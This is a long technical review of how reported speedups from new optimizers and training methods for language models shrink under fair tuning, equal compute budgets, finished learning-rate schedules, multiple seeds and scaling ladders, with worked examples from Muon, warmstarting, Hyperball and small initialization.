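Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, which should favour optimizers that average out noise, such as MARS and AdEMAMix. Larger batches leave less noise to remove, so matrix-based methods should do relatively better. The choice of batch size depends partly on hardware, because a large cluster needs large batches to keep all its chips busy.

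This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and better with larger ones. At 720 million parameters, they used batches of 1 million tokens, which is well within the range the other study used. MARS still ranked near the top.

Differences in tuning are a more likely cause at that size. Wen and colleagues used learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 for models with 520 million parameters, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, which they mostly carried over from smaller models. When Semenov and colleagues tested learning rates on a model with 124 million parameters, Soap and a version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate they tried. If higher rates would have worked better, their study understates the performance of both optimizers. Wen and colleagues also improved Muon's results by tuning a separate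 learning rate for the parameters that Muon leaves to AdamW.

Semenov and colleagues' experiments contain several tuning gaps. When they raised the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.5, Lion and Signum, another optimizer based on signs, beat standard AdamW in all but the longest runs. AdamW improved in the same way with the higher weight decay, so a paper that raised it only for a new optimizer could have reported a speedup that was due to the weight decay. The original version of Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices it trained, and adding it greatly improved the results at all three model sizes they tested.

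They also repeated a comparison of Soap and AdamW on a model with 583 million parameters. Soap did better with settings like those in the original Soap paper, which had taken them from widely used training programs. After they raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall further at the end and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW did better. Tuning some hyperparameters separately for each optimizer, as the Soap paper did, therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison if the others are poorly chosen.

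### How much of one gain survives tuning

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured the tuning gap directly for a single change to Muon. The experiment does not compare Muon with AdamW. Both recipes use Muon and differ only in how they apply weight decay. The usual rule multiplies each parameter w at every step t by

1 − η_t · λ

where η_t is the current learning rate and λ the weight decay. The new rule, which Apte proposed earlier in 2026, also multiplies λ by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak:

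1 − η_t · λ · (η_t / η_max)

The decay is then at full strength when the learning rate is highest and fades as the learning rate falls.

Xin tested the two rules on mixture-of-experts models of three sizes. Such models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. The three models had 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. All 81 runs used a single Nvidia T4, an inexpensive data-centre chip.

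With the same settings for both rules, the new one had a compute multiplier of 1.52 on the smallest model. Xin then tuned two quantities separately for each rule: the learning rate, and the product of the learning rate and weight decay, which determines how much the parameters shrink at each step. Tuning reduced the multiplier to 1.03 and the difference in loss from 0.0350 to 0.0026 bits per byte of text, so more than 90 percent of the original difference in loss arose because the shared settings suited the new rule better.

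The shared settings were too strong for both rules, putting the product at about five times its best value for the usual rule and about four times for the new one. Over a whole run, the new rule also applies only about 73 percent as much decay at the same settings. The excess decay therefore hurt the new rule less, giving it an advantage that the usual rule could have obtained from a lower weight decay.

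The small remaining gain is probably real on the smallest model. The new rule was better with all four random seeds, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0018 to 0.0034. It also appears to grow with size:

| Active parameters | Difference at shared settings | Difference after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
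| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The tuned figure for the smallest model is 0.0036 here instead of 0.0026 because the table's figures come from a simpler search that Xin could repeat at all three sizes. That search varies only the product and keeps the learning rate fixed.

The growth is much less certain than the tuning gap. The two larger models had only one seed per setting, and several of their estimated optima lay outside the range Xin had tried. The best settings predicted for the largest model from the two smaller ones were also off, which raised the loss by up to 0.002, two fifths of the difference that remained after tuning. Even the largest model has only one eightieth as many active parameters as that of Wen and colleagues. The experiment shows that a tuning gap can hide a small improvement that grows with size, but it can't establish how large that improvement would be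 in a commercial model.

### The twofold claim for Muon

The best-known claim of a twofold speedup for Muon comes from Moonshot AI. According to Wen and colleagues, Moonshot's scaling experiments used models with about 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters at 1× Chinchilla. Wen and colleagues tested models in an overlapping size range, so model size cannot explain why they measured speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 times instead of 2.

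A higher learning rate would probably improve Moonshot's AdamW baseline. Moonshot used peak rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues found that the best rate at 520 million parameters was 0.004 to 0.008, at least four times as high. At 1.2 billion parameters their best rate was 0.002, but this was also the lowest they list for that size, so the comparison is less conclusive. Moonshot's results on larger mixture-of-experts models are also inconclusive, because the company compared AdamW and Muon before the learning rate had fully decayed, which may favour Muon.

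Moonshot's method encouraged developers to use the same settings for both optimizers. It scales Muon's steps to about the same size as AdamW's, so developers can switch without searching for a new learning rate. *Muon* (2025), a separate paper on mixture-of-experts models, used the same scaling and reported that Muon needed only 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, with a slight improvement in larger models. It also reused one optimizer's hyperparameters for the other, so it is not an independent check on the tuning gap.

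A separate study from Essential AI, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), found a much smaller gain. Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, a token speedup of 1.11 to 1.18. The advantage stayed the same or grew as batch size increased.

The main reason to use Muon on big models may be that it works well with large batches, which let developers spread each step over more chips and finish sooner. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on 1 trillion tokens. With batches twice as large as AdamW's, Muon reached a lower loss and avoided the loss spikes seen with AdamW. This is evidence against a general reversal at 7 billion parameters, although the model has a different design from the one in Wen and colleagues' prediction and trained on far more tokens per active parameter.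 A lower loss at one size also does not show how the speedup changes with scale.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon or a variant of it. This adoption is not evidence of a twofold speedup, because a much smaller gain would justify switching. On a run as expensive as Grok 4's, a 1.1x speedup would save about $45 million if each token cost the same to process.

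Whether Muon's token savings also save time depends on the program and the batch size. Muon's extra calculation takes the same time at each step regardless of batch size, so it matters less with large batches. If it adds 10 percent to the compute per token, it cancels a token speedup of 1.1. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured a much larger overhead in small experiments. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW in every comparison with equal amounts of data, but its reference program spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer, and the language models reached a given quality sooner with AdamW. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the researchers allowed only one randomly chosen group of settings, so a developer with little time for tuning may not see its advantage.

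Even a real advantage in pretraining loss may not last through fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training on more specific material that usually follows. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining text, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, this reversal occurred at fewer tokens per parameter.

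## Equal budgets, finished runs and random variation

Even if researchers tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, the comparison can be wrong. The new method may get more computation, or the researchers may compare the runs before training has finished. The difference may also be luck, especially if they tried many ideas and published the best one.

### Counting the whole cost

Papers often plot the loss against the number of training steps, which is fair only if a step costs the same with both methods. The full accounting is:

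compute multiplier = baseline's cost / (preparation + steps × cost per step)

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time two methods add to training by picking the most useful examples as it runs. For the same number of steps, one took 1.7 times as long as ordinary training and the other 5.3 times as long. To reach the target loss in the same time as ordinary training, the first would need 41 percent fewer steps and the second 81 percent fewer.

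The computation used to prepare for a run counts towards the total, but it is easy to overlook because it happens before the run begins. Some methods need a separate model to score the training text, and others start from a smaller, already trained model. How much this preparation adds to each run depends on how often developers can reuse the result. A scoring model that takes 6 hours to train adds 50 percent to a single 12-hour run, but only 5 percent to each of ten such runs that share it. Some methods, such as ensembles of several models, use extra computation to get more out of limited text. That computation also counts towards the total.

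FLOP counts are also an incomplete measure, because they leave out the time that chips spend waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and they don't reflect that some operations are harder to run in parallel than others. Measured time includes these effects, but it varies between machines and even between runs on the same machine.

### Six methods with equal time

Kaddour and colleagues measured training time in what they call reference system time. This is the average time per step on one reference machine multiplied by the number of steps, regardless of which machine ran the training. They gave the baseline and six supposedly faster methods the same budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and tuned the settings of each method.

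Two of the methods reduce the compute needed per step. Layer stacking trains a shallow model first, then doubles its depth by placing a copy of its layers on top. Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers at each step, and more of them as training goes on. Two other methods select which examples to train on. Selective backprop mostly trains on the examples with the highest loss. RHO loss prioritizes examples on which the model does much worse than a small scoring model, which is meant to exclude text that is inherently unpredictable. The last two methods are the optimizers Lion and Sophia.

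The researchers tested the methods on versions of BERT and T5, two older designs that learn by filling in missing text instead of predicting the next token. On T5, they tested only layer stacking, layer dropping and the two optimizers. The table gives average scores after fine-tuning. BERT's scores are on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and T5's are on Super-Natural-Instructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions.

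| Method | BERT, 6 hours | BERT, 24 hours | T5, 6 hours | T5, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking gave T5 a clear advantage at 6 hours, but it was gone by 24 hours. On BERT, layer stacking still led by 1.1 points, but the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across three random seeds. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, the two were practically equal, at 58.7 and 58.6. Layer stacking also had a slightly lower training loss at 24 hours, but the gap had almost closed, which is roughly the pattern of a fixed saving.

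The methods that pick examples didn't improve training enough to make up for their extra computation. After 24 hours, the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) was 2.10 for the baseline, 2.16 for RHO loss and 2.18 for selective backprop. Kaddour and colleagues then repeated the 12-hour comparison without counting the time spent picking examples, so that all three methods completed the same number of steps. RHO loss then did slightly better than the baseline, with a loss of 2.19 against 2.21, but its GLUE score was lower. RHO loss also had an advantage in both comparisons because the researchers didn't count the 6 hours they spent training its scoring model.

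Sophia showed no speedup on BERT, even without counting the cost of its curvature estimates, which agrees with what Wen and colleagues later found on small models. The low GLUE scores of Lion and Sophia are harder to interpret, because both optimizers scored close to the baseline on SuperGLUE. Lion's GLUE score at 6 hours also had a standard deviation of 13.7 points across seeds, which suggests instability as much as slow learning.

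The study shows that the same method can look useful at 6 hours and useless at 24. But the BERT model had only 120 million parameters and every run used a single graphics chip, so we can't tell from these results what the methods would do in a large language model.

### Muon measured in time

The extra time a step takes also depends on how developers split training across chips. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters that generate images by gradually removing noise. These models use the same type of layers as language models. Each run used 256 Nvidia H100 chips and had 60,000 steps of 4,096 images each.

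After the same number of steps, Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW at every model size. At the end of training, images from the Muon-trained models also scored 15 to 19 percent better on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. But on the smallest model, a Muon step took 1.87 times as long as an AdamW step. The optimizer accounted for 41 to 45 percent of Muon's step time at all four sizes, so the overhead persisted as the models grew. It is far above the 10 percent that Wen and colleagues considered achievable with careful programming.

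Much of it comes from communication between chips. Each chip stores only some of the rows of a matrix. AdamW can update those rows without using the rest, but Muon's formula needs the whole matrix. In the standard program that Li and colleagues used, the chips exchange their rows at every step, and each chip then performs the same calculation on the complete matrix.

When the loss is plotted against time instead of steps, AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner than Muon at all four model sizes. Muon still finished with a lower loss, but it took longer to finish. On the smallest model, AdamW could have completed about 112,000 steps in the time Muon needed for 60,000, and the experiment doesn't show which optimizer would then have had the lower loss.

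A variant of Muon recovered part of the lost time by performing the full calculation only at every third step. At the other steps, it rescales each row of the averaged gradient separately, which requires little communication. This shortened the steps by 16 to 24 percent compared with ordinary Muon. For most of the range in which the training times overlapped, models trained with the variant produced better images than models trained with AdamW for the same time.

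### Starting from a smaller model

Layer stacking is one of a family of methods, called warmstarting or model growth, that build a large model from a smaller trained one instead of from random values. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested warmstarting on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 30 tokens per parameter. They widened the layers and kept the depth fixed. Their method multiplies the small model's weights by 0.4, fills the new positions in each matrix with zeros and then adds random noise to every weight. Without the noise, new parameters that start at exactly zero may receive no gradient and never change.

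Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains. They were largest in runs of fewer than 20 tokens per parameter (1× Chinchilla) and faded in longer runs.

Most of the analysis leaves out the compute used to train the small model. That is reasonable for someone who downloads a published model, but a developer who has to train the small model must count that compute. A model half the size, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, processes half the tokens, so it takes a quarter of the large model's training compute. The large run then has to be a quarter shorter to break even, which requires a token speedup of 1.33. A small model with a quarter of the parameters takes only a sixteenth of the compute, but it also gives the large model less to start from.

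Mallik and colleagues estimated how much difference this makes for a model with 287 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the largest growth factor (the large model's parameters divided by the small model's) at which warmstarting still matched training from scratch. A factor of 1 means warmstarting did not help. The percentages express each compute budget relative to that of the full run.

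| Compute, as a share of the full run | Small model free | Small model's training counted |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 52% | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 76% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 88% | 5.0 | 1 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 1 |

Counting the small model's training removed the whole advantage at the two largest budgets. Training the small model for longer does not necessarily help. It provides a better starting point, but Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the more text a model has already seen, the more slowly its loss falls during later training. The scaling exponent for the new text decreases with the logarithm of the number of tokens in the first stage.

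It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. Mallik and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to runs with a growth factor of about 2, which gave warmstarted models a limiting loss of 1.28, compared with 1.40 for models trained from scratch. If these fits were taken literally, a head start would lower the loss permanently. With the published constants, a warmstarted model of 1.2 billion parameters would stay ahead for any realistic amount of text, which contradicts the general finding that the gains from warmstarting fade. The constants are probably not reliable enough for extrapolation, as with the separate fits for each optimizer that Volkova and colleagues examined.

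### Unfinished runs

The loss in the middle of a run is a poor guide to the final loss. While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep jumping back and forth around good values, and they settle only when the rate decays. A run further along in its decay can therefore look better than one that would finish with the same or lower loss.

Suppose a baseline takes 24 hours to run 100,000 steps, and a new method with faster steps takes 18 hours. Both finish with the same loss. The researchers see that the baseline's loss was still much higher after 18 hours, and report that the new method is 1.33 times as fast. But at that point the baseline had completed only 75,000 steps and its learning rate had not finished decaying. If the researchers had planned the baseline as an 18-hour run, its learning rate would have finished decaying, and its final loss might have been about as low as the new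 method's.

Under the 2022 constants, training a baseline with 1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens instead of 20 billion raises its predicted loss by about 0.045. Any further difference at the 18-hour mark comes from the unfinished learning-rate decay. According to Kaddour and colleagues, the original papers on layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia all contained some version of this error. Moonshot's comparison of Muon and AdamW on mixture-of-experts models has a similar weakness.

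Loss curves can also cross before training ends. Mallik and colleagues tested an older warmstarting method, Net2Net, which copies parts of the small model and rescales them so that the enlarged model initially gives the same output. For a target of 135 million parameters, they estimated that Net2Net still beat training from scratch halfway through training for growth factors of up to 2.4. By the end, training from scratch was at least as good at every growth factor. Learning-rate decay was probably not the only cause, since Net2Net's advantage had been shrinking from the start.

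Unfinished runs can also put the new method at a disadvantage. In the image experiments, AdamW completed more steps than Muon in the same time, so its learning rate had decayed further whenever the two were compared at equal training times. This may explain part of AdamW's lead in time. The same problem may explain why the advantage of warmstarting disappeared so suddenly in the table above, just after the learning rate began to decay at 80 percent of the run. If the small model's training counts toward a fixed total, the large model has to stop earlier, and a loss taken from the middle of its longer run would come from a model whose learning rate had decayed less or not at all.

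The clean solution is to train a separate model for each budget and schedule its learning rate to finish decaying exactly when the budget runs out. An alternative that uses less compute is to keep the rate constant for most of a single run, save the model at several points, and continue from each of them with a short decay.

### Differences between seeds

Kim and colleagues measured how much results vary from seed to seed, using a model of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Across five runs, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed and 0.0072 when only the order of the text changed, so either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together.

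With that much noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012. In Wen and colleagues' longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters, the gap between Muon and AdamW was 0.004. Researchers would need about 34 runs per recipe to measure a gap of that size with a standard error of 0.002. Wen and colleagues' runs used nearly a thousand times as much text as the runs used to estimate the noise, so their noise may well have been smaller, but researchers would have to repeat some of them to find out.

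Repeating a comparison with different seeds can also show which results are reliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines models that train on artificial bracket sequences before they see ordinary text. The researchers repeated the comparison at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. The average score on a set of tests rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one of the seeds would have shown a similar gain. But the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so researchers using only one seed could have concluded either that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

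### Picking the luckiest result

Noise is more misleading when researchers try many ideas and keep the best. Suppose they test twenty useless tricks once each, and the measured improvement of each trick varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte. Any one trick is as likely to look harmful as helpful, but the best of the twenty will on average look 1.87 standard deviations better than the baseline, or about 0.0019 bits per byte. The gain that remained after tuning in Xin's experiment was not much larger, at 0.0026, though repeated runs with four seeds made luck a less likely explanation there.

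The apparent gain grows with the number of attempts. It averages 0.0012 for the best of five tricks and 0.0025 for the best of a hundred. Significance tests solve this problem only if they correct for the number of attempts. With twenty useless tricks, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes a test at the 5 percent level, and an 18 percent chance at the 1 percent level.

Tuning can introduce the same bias. If researchers try 100 settings for a new method and 10 for the baseline, and all the settings are equally good, the best result for the new method will still look better by about one standard deviation. Researchers can remove this bias by running the winning version again with new seeds and reporting only the new results. A method that doesn't help will then show no gain on average.

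Automated research makes it easy to run many experiments. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets an AI agent change the code for training a small model, train it for five minutes and keep the change if the score improves. Garry's List's *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab* reports that the program runs about 100 experiments per night and that it kept 15 improvements from a series of 83 experiments. If all 83 versions had been equally good, about five would have set a new record by chance, counting the first. Chance therefore can't easily explain all 15 improvements, but it could explain some.

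Some competitions have rules against lucky results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 percent, that the average loss meets this target. A separate track for optimizers counts training steps instead of time. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company, results on that track must also clear a noise threshold, to stop contestants from searching for good random seeds.

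These rules make it possible to confirm very small gains. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a May 2026 record that changed how the model's attention layers work and cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. The average loss over ten runs was below 3.28, with a p-value of about 0.0014. The number of steps fell by 2.1 percent, but training time on H200 chips fell by only 0.7 percent (0.55 of about 80 seconds) because each step took slightly longer.

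### What a fair comparison reports

- The total cost of each method in FLOP and in time on named hardware, including any scoring model or smaller starting model.
- The final loss of runs whose learning rate finished decaying at the end of the budget.
- Results for several budgets, because a gain at 6 hours may be gone at 24.
- The number of seeds and the spread of the results.
- How many ideas and settings the researchers tried for each method, and how the winner did when they ran it again with new seeds.

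## Settings that go wrong as models grow

Some gains shrink with size even in a fair comparison, because a setting or component that suits a small model no longer suits a larger one. The decline is real, but researchers can recover some of the gain by finding and correcting the faulty part. Two papers from June 2026 describe such cases, one involving weight decay and the other the random values from which training starts.

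### How weight decay controls turning

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* argues that weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters, mainly serves as an indirect way to control how fast a language model's large matrices change during training. The usual reason for using it is to keep a model from fitting chance patterns.

Language models contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. These layers would largely cancel the effect of doubling every weight in a typical matrix. The model's output therefore depends on the matrix's direction (the proportions between its weights) and hardly at all on its overall size. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures that size.

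A weight matrix's norm affects training because the same update turns a matrix with a small norm further than one with a large norm. An update of norm 1 turns a matrix of norm 100 by about 0.01 radians and a matrix of norm 50 by about 0.02.

Updates contain a lot of noise, which is usually almost perpendicular to the existing weights. A perpendicular step makes the matrix longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. Without weight decay, the matrix would keep growing and would turn less and less at each step. Weight decay stops the growth once the shrinking matches the lengthening. Let U be the size of the optimizer's update before multiplication by the learning rate η, and suppose that successive updates are unrelated. Each step then adds about η²U² to the squared size R², and a weight decay of λ removes about 2ηλR². The two balance at

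R = U · √(η / (2λ))

and each step turns the matrix by ηU/R, which comes to

turn per step = √(2ηλ)

AdamW and Muon average their gradients over several steps, which makes successive updates related and changes the constant, but the turn still depends mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay. Xin tuned this product in the experiment on weight decay rules. The Hyperball researchers tested the prediction with two AdamW runs with the same product, one with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, the other with 0.004 and 0.1. The training losses were almost the same, and the attention weights they measured ended up about twice as large in the second run, as the formula for R predicts.

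A developer who leaves weight decay at 0.1 and tunes only the learning rate therefore sets the turning speed indirectly. This control is also slow, because the size of the weights adjusts over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 1,250 steps in these two runs, and so lags behind whenever the learning rate changes.

### Hyperball

Hyperball sets the turning speed directly. It is a wrapper around an existing optimizer such as Adam or Muon, and it replaces weight decay with this update:

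W_new = R · norm(W − η · R · norm(u))

Here W is the matrix, u is the optimizer's update, R is the matrix's initial size, and norm rescales a matrix to size 1. The inner part of the formula takes a step of length ηR, and the outer part returns the matrix to size R. The matrix therefore moves on a sphere of radius R and turns by about η radians at each step. The wrapper applies only to the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. Adam still updates the embedding tables and the remaining small parameters, whose size can be meaningful.

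The researchers tested Hyperball on models with 1.2 billion parameters at 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, where Muon's lead over AdamW had shrunk to about 10 percent. With Hyperball, Muon's lead was 20 to 30 percent and grew with longer training. The Hyperball runs were slightly behind at first and overtook the others as the learning rate decayed, so a comparison midway through training would have missed the gain.

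These figures compare Muon with Hyperball to AdamW without it, so part of Muon's lead may come from Hyperball, which would help Adam too. In the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, Hyperball cut Adam's steps from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, though its loss improved slightly with it. On that small model, Adam needed 1.69 times as many steps as Muon when both used weight decay and 1.47 times as many when both used Hyperball.

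The speedup measurements come from a single model size, 1.2 billion parameters. They show that the old settings limited Muon's performance at that size, but not that its lead has stopped shrinking as models grow. Hyperball also improved Muon on a 130-million-parameter model, at every training length from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens. If it increases Muon's lead equally on small and large models, the lead would be larger at every size but could still shrink as models grow.

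A larger test is encouraging but less carefully controlled. The Marin project trained models with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, about 1× Chinchilla, and Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Under the 2022 constants, AdamW would need about 1.7 times as much text to close that gap, a larger difference than in the tuned comparisons at 1.2 billion parameters. But the developers chose the settings for both runs by hand, and in Wen and colleagues' tuning, halving AdamW's best learning rate raised its loss by about half that gap.

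### Small initialization

In the other case, researchers traced the decline to two specific components. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, varied the size of the random weights with which training begins. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of

σ = d^(−γ)

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.022, while γ = 1 gives 0.0005.

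Starting with the smaller weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 on a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 on one with 1.5 billion. A difference of 0.003 is too small to tell reliably from seed noise, so the method looked useless at the larger size.

One cause was a constant in the normalization layers. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a list of numbers by

√(mean square + ε)

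The constant ε prevents division by zero and is usually 0.00001, which should be negligible. But smaller starting weights also make the numbers inside the model smaller. Hang and colleagues estimate that with γ = 1, the mean square of these numbers at the start of training is 1/d². At a width d of 2,048, that is 0.00000024, about a fortieth of ε. The division then brings the numbers up to a size of only 0.15 instead of the standard 1.

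The fault gets worse as width increases. By the same formula, the numbers would reach 0.38 at a width of 768. With the usual starting weights, they are at least 0.99 at both widths, which explains why developers could leave ε unchanged for years.

The other cause was in the attention layers, where each head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. Models often put a large share of this weight on the first token of a text, even when it has little to do with the current one. At 1.5 billion parameters, small initialization increased the average share on the first token by about 0.11. Hang and colleagues countered this with gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a learned factor, so a head can contribute little without putting much weight on an irrelevant token.

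The table gives the reduction in loss from each change in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Change | Usual initialization | Small initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Then add gated attention | 0.004 | 0.047 |

Both changes barely matter with the usual initialization, so their benefit depends on small initialization. Together they increase the advantage of small initialization at this size from 0.003 to about 0.08. Hang and colleagues estimate that small initialization then helps as much as making the model 79 percent larger, and that the gain persists over the sizes they tested. They found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion total parameters.

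Making the starting weights even smaller doesn't help. Each layer adds its output to its input, and Hang and colleagues calculate that the total added at the start of training is about d^(1−γ) times as large as the original input. With γ = 1, the ratio is 1 at any width d. With γ above 1, the layers contribute too little, and the loss rose again in the experiments.

The largest dense model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so some other component could cancel the gain in a model a hundred times as large. But the study shows that a scaling trend depends on the whole training recipe. Anyone extrapolating the decline from 0.05 to 0.003 would have concluded that small initialization wouldn't help large models, but changing ε and the attention layers was enough to restore the gain.

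### Carrying the learning rate to a larger model

Developers can't search for the best settings at full size, so they need a rule for predicting them from small runs. Wen and colleagues predicted each setting with a fitted formula. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares such a formula with μTransfer, the best-known alternative.

μTransfer prescribes how to change the starting weights and the learning rate of each type of matrix as a model gets wider. If the theory behind it holds, the best base learning rate stays the same, so developers can tune a small model and calculate the settings of the large one. Later researchers extended the rules to deeper models and longer runs.

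For the fitted formula, Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates. They used about 120 billion tokens per model and extrapolated the losses to longer runs. The best learning rate followed

η = 38.46 · N^−0.2219 · D^−0.3509

The best learning rate falls to 60 percent of its previous value when a model has ten times as many parameters, and to 45 percent when it trains on ten times as much text. If both increase tenfold, the old rate is almost four times too high.

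Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with each method. The models that used the fitted formula scored higher throughout training on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on its Chinese counterpart. They also searched for separate learning rates for four groups of parameters, but these worked no better than a single rate, which removes one of the reasons for using μTransfer. However, the learning rate in these runs never decayed, so the comparison doesn't show which model would have been better at the end.

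Another approach is to change the optimizer so that the best learning rate changes less as models grow. The Hyperball researchers varied the depth of narrow models from 4 to 512 layers, training each on 10 billion tokens. The best rate varied by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon, but by only 1.4 when either was combined with Hyperball, which was a single step in their search. It changed just as little when they widened a 4-layer model from 128 to 2,048. These are unusual shapes for a language model. All runs also used the same amount of text, so the tests don't show whether the best rate remains as stable when the amount of text grows with the model.

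If such a rule predicts the best learning rate well for the baseline but poorly for the new method, the multiplier will fall as models grow, even though the method hasn't become worse.

### Testing on a scaling ladder

To catch a fading gain before the expensive run, developers test each change on a scaling ladder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure for one language model. The developers trained every model on the ladder with the same number of tokens per active parameter and fitted the baseline's losses with

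L = a · C^b + c

where C is training compute and b is negative. They tested every change against this curve to see how its compute multiplier developed as the models grew. From time to time they combined many proposed changes, trained the next-larger model, and adopted the combination as the new baseline if the result matched their projection. This is much cheaper than testing every change at the larger size, but a combination can pass even if one of its parts has become harmful.

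Hugging Face, which publishes open models and tools, followed a similar principle for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The company's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) calls this approach "derisking" and advises developers never to change anything without first testing that it helps. Each change that works becomes part of the baseline for the next test. The company admits that the components interact and that nobody has the compute to test every combination.

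Such a procedure can miss gains that depend on combining changes. At 1.5 billion parameters, small initialization alone lowered the loss by 0.003, the lower ε alone by 0.001, and gated attention, with the lower ε already in place, by 0.004. A developer who tried these changes separately on the usual recipe would probably have rejected all three, but together they lowered the loss by nearly 0.09. A ladder can show that a gain is fading, but researchers need some idea of the cause to know which other component to change.

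Hugging Face also reports that promising results from small experiments sometimes didn't carry over to the full model, and that it restarted a training run after 1 trillion tokens. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 13 times as much as the longest run in Wen and colleagues' study. Hugging Face also mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, which divides individual matrices among several chips. Developers need this technique mainly for models too large for one chip, so experiments on small models may never run the faulty code.

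### Keeping repetition the same

A ladder can also mislead if the small runs repeat text less often than the large one will. Suppose the final run has 10 trillion tokens and takes 20 percent of them from a high-quality collection of 500 billion tokens. It will go through that collection four times. A small run of 20 billion tokens with the same mixture needs only 4 billion from the collection, so it doesn't repeat any of it. If the developers test raising the collection's share to 40 percent, the final run would go through it eight times, but the small run still wouldn't repeat any. The small run would therefore make the new mixture look better than it is at full scale.

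The remedy is to cut the collection to 1 billion tokens for the small run, so that it also makes four passes. The Beam developers call this "data-limited subsampling". Microsoft did the same for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of the company's technical report, the developers reduced the data at each step of their ladder to imitate the repetition in the final run.

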